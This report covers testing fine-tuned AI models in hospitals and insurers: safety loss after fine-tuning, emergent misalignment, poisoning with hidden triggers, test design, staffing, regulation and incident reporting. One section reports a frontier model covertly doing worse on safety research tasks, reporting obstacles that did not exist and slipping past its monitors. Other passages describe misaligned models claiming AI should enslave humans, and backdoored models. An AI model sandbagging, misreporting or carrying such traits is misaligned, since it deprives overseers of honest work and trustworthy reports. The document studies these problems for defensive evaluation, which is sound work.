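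### Why the studies disagree

Two studies by overlapping teams at Canada's National Research Council reached quite different conclusions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B both became substantially more harmful when trained on either Alpaca or Dolly, based on their responses to 440 unsafe requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) covers four models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and tested on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harm generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training.

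| Study | Model and training data | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, general chat | Worst-rated answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, general chat | Worst-rated answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | Requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B, legal | Requests not refused | 8.5% | 10.2% |
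| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, yes-or-no reading questions | Answers judged unsafe | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, science | Answers judged unsafe | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure safety. Llama 8B, after training on mathematics, looked safer than its base model on one set of requests and less safe on another. A smaller Qwen model's unsafe answers appeared to rise from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice questions, but it had started answering safety questions with a single letter, and the AI judge rated many of those letters unsafe. Paramkusham found that a program searching for phrases such as "I can't" missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, so a legal model that failed to refuse 10% of requests appeared to have failed to refuse 70%.

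Chance also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with unsafe requests. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. One recipe produced a model that complied with 73% of unsafe requests when trained with one seed, and a model that complied with 82% when trained with another.

These results suggest that ordinary, accurate business data can cause anything from a slight improvement to a loss of around ten points in a small recent model. The larger losses in the table come from older models and general chat data. But Paramkusham trained on exam questions, contracts and financial text, not ward notes or claims files, so a hospital or insurer has to measure the effect of its own records rather than look it up.

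### When wrong answers spread

Fine-tuning on bad examples can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also make the model misbehave on subjects the examples didn't cover. In February 2025 researchers reported this effect in a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and called it emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

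Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. Their misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a hospital that tested only refusals could have approved one.

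Training on bad professional advice has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions in fields including health, law and personal finance, with 6,000 questions per field. Every set caused significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. That should worry an insurer training a model on old files that contain plausible but unjustified claim refusals.

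The most systematic measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who tested eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They compared every fine-tuned model with its base on eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items and leaving out items from the field of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

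shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 50% of tests before training and 70% afterwards would have a shift of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, whereas Betley and colleagues had found the effect clearest in the newest models they tried. Qwen may have changed so little because its unusual design meant that the LoRA training didn't reach much of the network.

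A low average can hide a serious change in one area. Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.425 for deception, more than five times its overall shift. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight general questions and report one rate. On average, the eight models scored zero on those questions after training on insecure code, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models hardly changed. This is the best evidence that a hospital with accurate records faces little risk of emergent misalignment. However, real records contain mistakes, and most of the experiments used synthetic data with consistently bad answers. Betley and colleagues mention a test in which training on wrong answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the model's answers tended to become incoherent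 too.

### Corrupted and synthetic training data

Someone could also deliberately corrupt the training data, which engineers call data poisoning. In the best-known medical case, Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch and reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made a model more likely to give harmful medical answers. The corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

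Paramkusham's results look more reassuring, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a hospital fine-tunes a model on records that contain wrong doses. Half of the fine-tuning runs used data with misleading statements added to about 60% of the examples, and this made no consistent difference to refusals or truthfulness. However, in most of those examples the answer the model had to learn was still correct, and neither test measured medical accuracy.

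Poisoning can also stay hidden until a particular word or phrase appears in a request. Qi and colleagues built a model with such a trigger. It gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, which looks fairly safe, and to 63.3% with it. A hospital can't test every possible phrase, so it has to control who can add or change training records, keep a copy of the exact dataset and have clinicians check a random sample.

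Synthetic data need a further check. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate lists of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. If a hospital uses AI to write practice patient notes, it should therefore record which model wrote them and how that model had behaved in tests, as well as reading the notes.

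### What might cause the damage

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats weakened refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new material. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Llama on the same questions with either human answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers left harm only slightly above the base model's level and far below the level after training on human answers. The training steps were the same, so the new content probably caused most of the increase in harm. Medical models may also refuse less because training on exam questions rewards them for answering every time.

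Forgetting doesn't easily explain why a model trained on bad code talks about enslaving humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that the base model already contains a pattern of internal activity linked to a badly behaved character, and that narrow training strengthens this pattern. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned produced misalignment, which is good evidence that the pattern is a cause. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the tendency, so an organisation may be better off retraining on corrected data than repairing a misaligned model.

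### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, and the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't bring the rate down to the original model's 5.5%.

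Adding the wrong safety examples can make a model refuse less often. When Paramkusham mixed in answers from a public dataset often used for safety training, failures to refuse rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and by 45 points for the medical version of Gemma trained on clean data. Most of the examples were helpful answers rather than refusals. Results also varied widely between seeds. Three runs of the financial version failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of requests. An organisation that adds safety examples should read them first and test the resulting model like any other new model.

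Mixing ordinary conversation into the fine-tuning data may reduce emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that were half bad advice and half general chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth, a Qwen3-8B model trained on risky financial advice, still misbehaved 18% of the time. Stopping training early is less promising, because Betley and colleagues found no clear point at which a model had learned its task but not yet become misaligned.

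Other methods, such as SafeLoRA, alter the weights. SafeLoRA adjusts the added LoRA weights so that they interfere less with the base model's safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried it on Llama 8B after mathematics training. The safest version gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of requests instead of 6.9%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Another version cut unsafe answers to 3.2% and kept nearly all the accuracy. With Qwen3-8B and science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA.

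*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen a fine-tuned model's refusals by copying a pattern into it from the base model. A public medical version of Llama-2 refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated jailbreak succeeded against it 31% of the time. A simplified version of the method cut this to 4%. The method needs the weights of both models, so a hospital can't apply it to a model that a provider hosts.

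### A before-and-after procedure

Before any training, the organisation should run the base model through its full set of safety tests and save the scores, answers, model version and settings. Without this record, it can't tell whether the fine-tuning caused a fault. After every training run, including a routine update, it should repeat the tests with the same requests, settings and judge. Staff should also read a sample of the answers. Doing so would have exposed both the single letters and the curly apostrophes. They should test the exact model file they plan to use, since a model from another run of the same recipe may behave differently.

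The test requests should include harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of unsafe requests. A hospital pharmacist, for example, has good reason to ask what dose of a drug is lethal. Some unsafe requests should come from the organisation's own field, such as a request to alter a patient's notes after a mistake or to cite a policy clause that doesn't exist. Chhabra and colleagues had an AI model propose 2,000 candidate requests each for law and finance, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. An insurer could do the same in a few days. A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse unsafe requests, so the tests also need ordinary open questions that check separately for deception, discrimination and flattery.

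Testing the model on local cases shows whether it does its job. The cases should be recent, and no patient or customer should appear in both the training and the test data. Past decisions are a poor standard for judging the model if some were unfair, so experienced staff should decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the original outcome. To check for bias, an insurer could take 500 claims, change only the neighbourhood in each and see whether the model's decisions change.

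A model may also reveal records from its training data, for example by including a patient's psychiatric history in a reply to a ward clerk. Engineers can test for this by adding records of invented patients to the training data, each with a random six-digit number. After fine-tuning, they give the model the beginning of each record and check whether it supplies the number. A more sensitive test ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model has memorised none of the invented records, the true number should on average rank near the middle. If the true numbers regularly rank in the top thousand, the model has retained some information about them, even if it never outputs them. Including some records once and others ten times shows how much repetition increases the risk.

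The last tests cover the whole system, including its document search, filters and tools. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research showing that document retrieval can change a model's safety. An insurer can run the model in a copy of its claims system filled with invented customers. Testers then compare the model's summary of its actions with the logs, try to make it act without approval, and hide misleading instructions in a document it will read. They should give the model tasks in the same format that staff use. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from their code-trained models when they asked for answers formatted as code, so a model trained on claims forms might behave worse when filling in a form than in a chat.

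The organisation should set its limits for release before it sees any results. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept a small loss of safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to answer clinical questions from its staff. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
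| Correct answers on 1,000 local cases | 78% | 86% | At least 82% | Pass |
| Refusals of 400 unsafe requests | 96% | 91% | A fall of no more than 2 points | Fail |
| Answers to 400 harmless requests that sound dangerous | 93% | 95% | At least 92% | Pass |
| Planted records revealed, out of 50 | None planted | 0 | 0 | Pass |

If the hospital had averaged the model's accuracy and refusal rates into one score, that score would have risen from 87% to 88.5%, even though the model would now fail to refuse 18 of every 200 unsafe requests instead of 8.

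The number of requests determines whether a test can detect such a fall. For two separate sets of requests, the approximate number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With p₁ = 0.96 and p₂ = 0.91, the hospital needs 7.84 × 0.1203 / 0.0025, or about 378 requests. With 100, it would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the fall. To detect a fall from 96% to 94%, it would need nearly 1,900.

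Giving both models the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because the hospital can look at the requests on which they differ. Suppose the fine-tuned model answered 26 requests that the base model had refused, and refused 6 that the base model had answered. It then refused 20 fewer of the 400 requests, a fall of 5 percentage points. If training had made no difference, a split as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 1,900 tests. The 95% range for the fall is roughly 2.3 to 7.7 points, all of it above the limit of 2, so the hospital shouldn't release the model. It could add better refusal examples, retrain and run every test again, preferably with some new requests so that it doesn't just train the model to pass the test.

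The leakage test found none of the 50 planted records, but the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the hospital might plant several hundred next time.

### Which risks depend on the base model

Some risks matter for any in-house model that affects people, however small. They include wrong answers on local cases, unfair decisions, leaked records, false accounts by the model of its own work, and unauthorised actions through its tools.

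Help with biological weapons or advanced hacking is different, because the model must also be capable of giving it. Henderson and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly exposes what a base model could already do. A small model that stops refusing questions about pathogens can still give only the information it has, so a short check of such refusals is probably enough for a small, narrow model. The same loss of refusals in a highly capable model could be dangerous, even if the organisation uses the model only to summarise claims. For a highly capable model, someone has to repeat the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and test whether the model tries to evade oversight.

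The risks also depend on who can get access to the model. A public chatbot will receive far more hostile requests than a tool for 50 claims handlers. Theft is a smaller concern for an in-house model built on open weights than for a frontier lab's model, because the thief could have downloaded the base model for free. The thief would still gain the results of the organisation's own training, including any private records the model has memorised.

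An insurer should review its list of tests whenever it changes the base model. If it moves its claims assistant from an 8-billion-parameter model to the much larger Kimi, it may need the tests for dangerous capabilities even though its training data and its staff's use of the tool have not changed.

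## Finding enough people to evaluate many models

A full round of testing on one fine-tuned model can take a small team weeks, and an overseer of in-house models may have hundreds of builders to oversee. The builders will have to do most of the testing themselves, so it helps to know how much they already do.

### How much hospitals test already

In its survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals that use predictive AI whether they check it on their own patients' data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers for 2024.

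| Check | At least a few models | Most or all models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first and last columns add up to 95% to 97%, so hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. Far more often, the person answering, typically the chief information officer, didn't know. If the head of IT can't say whether anyone has checked the models for bias, a regulator will have trouble finding out too.

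The share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found almost the same rates in the same surveys, and also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. A change that large in one year may partly reflect who filled in the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who made a model can't ask the maker for test results.

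Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, got somewhat lower rates from the 2024 survey, probably because they included hospitals whose models weren't connected to the record system. They found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of them, and 32.6% didn't do any of the three that consistently. Of the latter hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI in their record systems.

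In Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey and found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had developed their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. The link with in-house development makes sense, since a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. But the people who build a model may also be the ones who test it, and the survey doesn't show how independent the testers were. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four groups. Several groups may be checking the models, or each may assume that another is doing it.

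The survey also gives little information about the quality of the testing. A hospital that compared last year's predictions with outcomes in a spreadsheet and a hospital that ran a six-month silent trial would both count as having tested for accuracy. Risk scores are also easier to test than models that write clinical notes. A hospital can check a sepsis risk score against whether the patient developed sepsis, but two doctors may disagree about whether a summary left out something important.

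### What one local test found

The best-known example of what local testing can reveal is a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They tested a sepsis model that Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals, comparing its scores with what had happened to patients in 38,455 past hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

The researchers used the area under the curve to measure how well the model ranked patients. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had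 sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the number of alarms and missed cases, but not the 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

The researchers needed the model's scores, ordinary patient records and people who could define sepsis and analyse the data, but not the model's code or any help from Epic. Any hospital using the model had the scores and records, but few had a research group with time to spare. Epic later released a new version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. That may well work better in each hospital, but it also means that a single team can no longer check one model for everybody, because each site has a different version.

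### Who tests frontier models, and what they miss

Besides the labs' own evaluation teams, METR and the US and UK government institutes test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Each model also gets much more testing than any hospital could manage. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5, which is at least 50 person-weeks on one kind of test.

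Even this much effort doesn't catch every problem. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a fault in GPT-6 Astra, which staff had noticed giving up on approaches that were working and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented as safety research in one version and as research on making AI more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause. OpenAI acknowledged that for some tasks, such as training models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

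A small team can run a matched test like this. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a drop from 16% to 10% takes about 490 graded items for each version, or somewhat more if many items belong to the same task. An insurer could give its claims agent the same files twice, describing the work once as routine and once as an audit of past refusals, and compare how thoroughly the agent reads them. The difficult part is thinking of the comparison, which OpenAI's staff did only after seeing odd behaviour in daily use.

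OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case from a few months earlier, in which a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. If a lab with a large evaluation team needs to monitor a model in use, so does a hospital with three analysts. The hospital figures drop most for checks after launch, from 79% for at least a few models to 58% for most or all.

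### Counting the person-years

The roughly 950 US hospitals that have some generative AI they built themselves give a sense of how large the shortage could be. That figure is a rough estimate and includes hospitals that have only written prompts. If each hospital has two such models and testing one takes ten person-weeks, which are both guesses, testing them all would take 950 × 2 × 10 = 19,000 person-weeks. At about 47.5 working weeks a year, that is 400 person-years, or a year of full-time work for four times the UK institute's 2025 technical staff.

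Most of this work would be duplicated, and three changes could reduce it. First, hospitals in the same system could share a test when they share a model. If five hospitals share each system's tools, as guessed earlier, about 270 builders would have 540 models between them. Each of the other 680 hospitals would still need to check the two shared models on its own patients, since the Michigan study shows how much performance can differ from the published figure. I assume a local check takes one week.

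A central body could also test the common base models once. Assume that nearly all adapted models are built on five base models, that testing each base model thoroughly takes 100 person-weeks, and that this cuts the work on every adapted model from ten weeks to six. Finally, testers could concentrate on the riskiest third of the models and give the rest a one-week check with no local follow-up.

| Arrangement | Calculation (person-weeks) | Total | Person-years |
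|---|---|---|---|
| Every hospital tests alone | 1,900 × 10 | 19,000 | 400 |
| Systems share tests | 540 × 10 + 1,360 × 1 | 6,760 | 142 |
| Base models also tested once | 5 × 100 + 540 × 6 + 1,360 × 1 | 5,100 | 107 |
| Models also sorted by risk | 5 × 100 + 180 × 6 + 360 × 1 + 453 × 1 | 2,393 | 50 |

Under these assumptions, sharing within systems accounts for most of the time saved. Testing the base models once saves the least, because it can't replace the tests on local cases, which take most of the time. Testing base models would be a better option if they were very dangerous or if the government institutes were going to test them anyway.

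Fifty person-years is manageable for a country the size of the United States, but it covers only one round of testing. If hospitals retrain the 180 high-risk models every three months and each of the three extra versions takes two weeks to retest, the total rises to about 73 person-years. A model's risk can also change without retraining. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, told insurance regulators that frontier models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when the UK institute allowed them ten times as many tokens (NAIC, 2026). A hospital that gives its model more time, better tools or wider permissions may therefore need to test it again.

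Some models could be sorted into the wrong group. If a tenth of the 360 models in the lower group belonged in the upper one, 36 risky models would get a one-week check. Imsirovic suggested looking at how much the decision matters, how much the system can do by itself, whether the company can explain its results, how quickly it can change and how far the company depends on a supplier. These criteria are sensible, and an overseer could collect most of the answers in a short form, but would be relying on the builder to fill it in accurately.

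A total doesn't show whether the right people are available, either. Testing a clinical model requires doctors to judge the answers, analysts to handle the data and someone who understands fine-tuning. A hospital has plenty of doctors, though they are busy, and it may have no one who understands fine-tuning. The estimate also leaves out all insurers, logistics firms and government agencies, as well as the predictive models that hospitals build.

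### Shared laboratories and test kits

Scarce specialists could evaluate models for more organisations if they worked in shared laboratories. In December 2023, Nigam Shah and colleagues, including leaders of CHAI and two federal health officials, proposed a nationwide network of such "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal JAMA. A laboratory would hold records from several hospitals, run a model on them and report how well it performed for different groups of patients. For a small hospital that buys its AI, this could be the only independent test of the models it uses.

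Some Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that the organisations behind the plan included large companies and hospital systems that develop AI themselves and might judge their competitors. This conflict of interest would be worse if a laboratory's certificate became a condition of sale. It would matter less if the laboratories published their methods and had to send their owners' models elsewhere for testing.

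The practical obstacle for in-house models is access. A hospital could send its model's weights to the laboratory, but the weights may contain memorised patient records. It could instead let the laboratory's staff work on the hospital's computers, which protects the records but takes more time per model. In either case, the laboratory's patients differ from the hospital's, so a good result would show only that the model can work. The hospital would still have to find out whether it works on its own wards and how nurses respond to its alarms.

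Vendors can also give customers tools to do the testing themselves. Epic has released a free software package called seismometer that lets hospitals compare a model's predictions with their own outcomes and break the results down by group, so analysts don't have to write everything from scratch. It is less useful for a model that writes text, because the hospital first has to decide what counts as a correct answer. A company that supplies tools for testing its own model may also leave out unfavorable comparisons, though hospitals can add their own measures if the software is open.

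Developers of open-weight models could package their own safety tests in the same way, with the settings and original scores, so that anyone who downloads the weights can rerun the tests after training the model further.

### Benchmarks and automated testing

Shared benchmarks are the cheapest option. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. Few hospitals could have paid for that much expert time, but any of them can use the benchmark. A regulator could also compare scores from many builders if the builders all used the same settings.

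But HealthBench scores only cover what is in the test, and none of it comes from a particular hospital's wards. Builders can also train on a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose. A regulator could keep some of the questions secret and replace them every year, but someone would then have to write new ones and run the tests for the builders. Insurance is further behind because the material for a realistic claims benchmark is in companies' private files. Regulators could commission a set of invented claims, which would be a fairly small project compared with testing each insurer separately.

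AI can also do much of the grading. If a doctor needs five minutes to grade each of a hospital model's answers to 1,000 local cases, the full set takes 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. If another AI model grades all the answers and the doctor rechecks a random 150, the doctor's share falls to 12.5 hours. The doctor can also use the recheck to estimate the grader's error rate. If the doctor disagrees with 15 of the 150 grades, the true rate is probably between 6% and 16%. A grader with that error rate would be accurate enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points in the hospital model's accuracy, but not a drop of two.

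The errors may also not be random. A grader built on the same base model as the one it marks could share its blind spots, and the single-letter answers in the previous section show how badly a grader can misread an unusual format. The OpenAI study raises a more awkward problem, because testing other models is safety work. An AI tester that did worse work when it disliked the task could report finding nothing. A hospital can guard against this by planting known faults, such as 20 wrong doses, among the answers and checking how many the tester finds.

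Automation works best for broad surveys. Imsirovic told regulators that the UK institute, with the Bank of England, had reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change outside systems had grown from about a quarter of usage to 65%, and the number of servers able to make payments had risen from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. No team could have examined all these tools by hand. The figures help a regulator decide what to worry about, but they don't show whether any particular insurer's payment agent is safe.

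### What insurance regulators are trying

Insurance regulators in the United States are leaving the testing to companies and checking the evidence. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes a pilot in which twelve states used a common set of questions, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, from March and planned to continue through September. The NAIC has renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry. The August version had four parts:

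- Exhibit A covers how many AI systems and models a company uses in each area, such as claims or pricing, and how many directly affect consumers. Regulators can also request an inventory with a risk rating for each model.
- Exhibit B covers governance. Companies have to say, for instance, whether the people who test an in-house system are independent of its developers, and whether they cut staff when they introduced a system that affects consumers.
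- Exhibit C covers each high-risk model, including its version, developer, known limits, most recent test and any action regulators have taken over it.
- Exhibit D covers the data, from loss records to social media and voice analysis, and which outside suppliers provided them.

The insurer with the unfair claims model could avoid the uncomfortable questions in Exhibit C by rating the model "moderate" and leaving it out, because companies set their own criteria for high risk. An examiner who compared the inventory with the list of high-risk models might notice the omission, since claims denials count as a direct effect on consumers. Exhibit C also has no specific question about the base model, although states can add their own questions. An insurer that had fine-tuned Kimi might therefore describe the result simply as internal.

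The bigger limit is that examiners read a company's account of its tests and don't run the model themselves, so a well-written report on a badly designed test could satisfy them. Imsirovic recommended asking for examples in which monitoring led to a change or a person overruled the system. He said a dashboard is weak evidence if it never changes anything. When he asked insurers about governance, they most consistently answered that a human was in the loop, but he hadn't seen much of this in writing.

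The states had to build their own expertise as they went. By June, their staff had received several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, and were holding weekly calls to compare notes, according to NAIC minutes (2026). They also coordinated so that companies in the same group didn't receive duplicate requests. An insurer can point a state to an answer it has already given another state, which saves both of them work.

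Industry groups objected from the start, complaining in a joint letter in December 2025 that the pilot was one-sided, had no fixed duration and could lead to penalties (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Life insurers wanted the questions developed further before any pilot. Property insurers asked whether participation was voluntary, and the law firm Foley concluded in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that participation could be mandatory in some states. Consumer advocates, by contrast, thought the NAIC's approach was too weak and too close to the industry, according to Hilton (2025) in *Switching Sides*.

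The objection about duration became much weaker once the NAIC published a timetable. The industry was right that the definitions were vague, and NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes shows that regulators rewrote several of them, including how they distinguish a model from a system. The worry about penalties is harder to settle. Companies have a reason to classify fewer models as high-risk if honest answers lead to fines, but if honest answers never do, a company loses little by admitting that its model is unfair and continuing to use it.

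The goals in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* were to learn whether the questions help insurers explain their governance and help regulators understand it, to improve the questions and later reviews, and to identify training needs. The pilot wasn't designed to show whether the process finds faulty models. The updates through August describe better wording and good cooperation but don't say how many problems were found. The working group planned to consider adopting a final version at the NAIC's November meeting, but it isn't clear whether the vote took place.

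Two of the pilot states are already going further. In November California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorised actions, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. If insurers had to keep testing, examiners would have test results to review, which they can't get from a questionnaire if an insurer has never tested its model.

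### Who pays

Frontier labs pay for their own evaluation teams, taxpayers fund the government institutes, and METR relies on donations and doesn't charge the labs it evaluates. Donors are unlikely to pay to test several hundred hospital models, so the money has to come from the builders, their customers or the state.

If a person-year costs $200,000 (another assumption), the 400 person-years in the first calculation would cost $80 million, or about $84,000 for each of the 950 hospitals. The 73 person-years with sharing, sorting and regular retests would cost about $15 million, or roughly $54,000 for each of the 270 builders. A twenty-hospital system could easily afford that. An independent rural hospital might not, and Huang and colleagues call for targeted support for hospitals with few resources. Such a hospital could also buy a tested model instead of building one, which may be safer.

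States usually bill insurers for the cost of examining them, so more thorough AI examinations wouldn't need a larger public budget, although the states would still have to find the examiners. Hospitals have no equivalent billing system. A laboratory that depends on fees from the hospitals it tests has a reason to be lenient, because those hospitals can take their next model to another laboratory. A levy on all builders, with the regulator choosing who tests which model, would remove that incentive but would probably need a new law.

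## Collecting incident reports and correcting faulty models

Even well-funded testing misses rare faults. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, a test on 1,000 local cases has about a 10% chance of catching one. After launch, someone has to notice the mistake, report it to a person who can act on it, and get the model fixed everywhere it runs.

### A wrong dose in a discharge letter

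Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a downloaded model to draft discharge letters. A patient takes methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, once a week, but the model writes "once a day" in the draft, and a busy doctor signs it. Daily methotrexate can be fatal. Ten days later the patient is in intensive care, where a pharmacist finds the error.

A pharmacist files a safety report under "wrong dose" about a letter that a model drafted and a doctor signed. Nothing on the letter shows that a model was involved, so the safety team treats the case as the doctor's slip. The team reminds everyone to check their letters while the model continues to draft them.

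The US veterans' health system could easily miss incidents involving AI, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff can use two general chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for writing notes. The system for reporting errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year but had no category for AI, and inspectors who searched it for any mention of AI found none.

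It is much more likely that staff weren't recording AI's part in incidents than that AI had played no part in any. The AI lead at the department's patient safety centre told inspectors that a safety manager might classify a case by what happened to the patient, without mentioning the AI tool. The department also had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. Of those hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

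The patient safety centre asked in 2025 to add AI to the form's list of causes, but the Defense Department shares the system, and no decision followed. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General issued an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The health system then agreed to add a category for AI-related events and train staff to report them, with a target date of April 2027. A new category only helps if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. An automatic label on every AI-drafted record would be more useful, because the pharmacist would have seen it on the letter.

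Once the hospital suspects the model, it has to work out what happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes adapting the meetings in which doctors have long reviewed deaths and complications. Reviewers would accept near misses and cases in which AI plausibly contributed, even if this was uncertain. They would reconstruct the events, classify the failure and track whether anyone corrected it. For the methotrexate letter, they would need the notes the model received, its draft, the exact model version and the doctor's edits.

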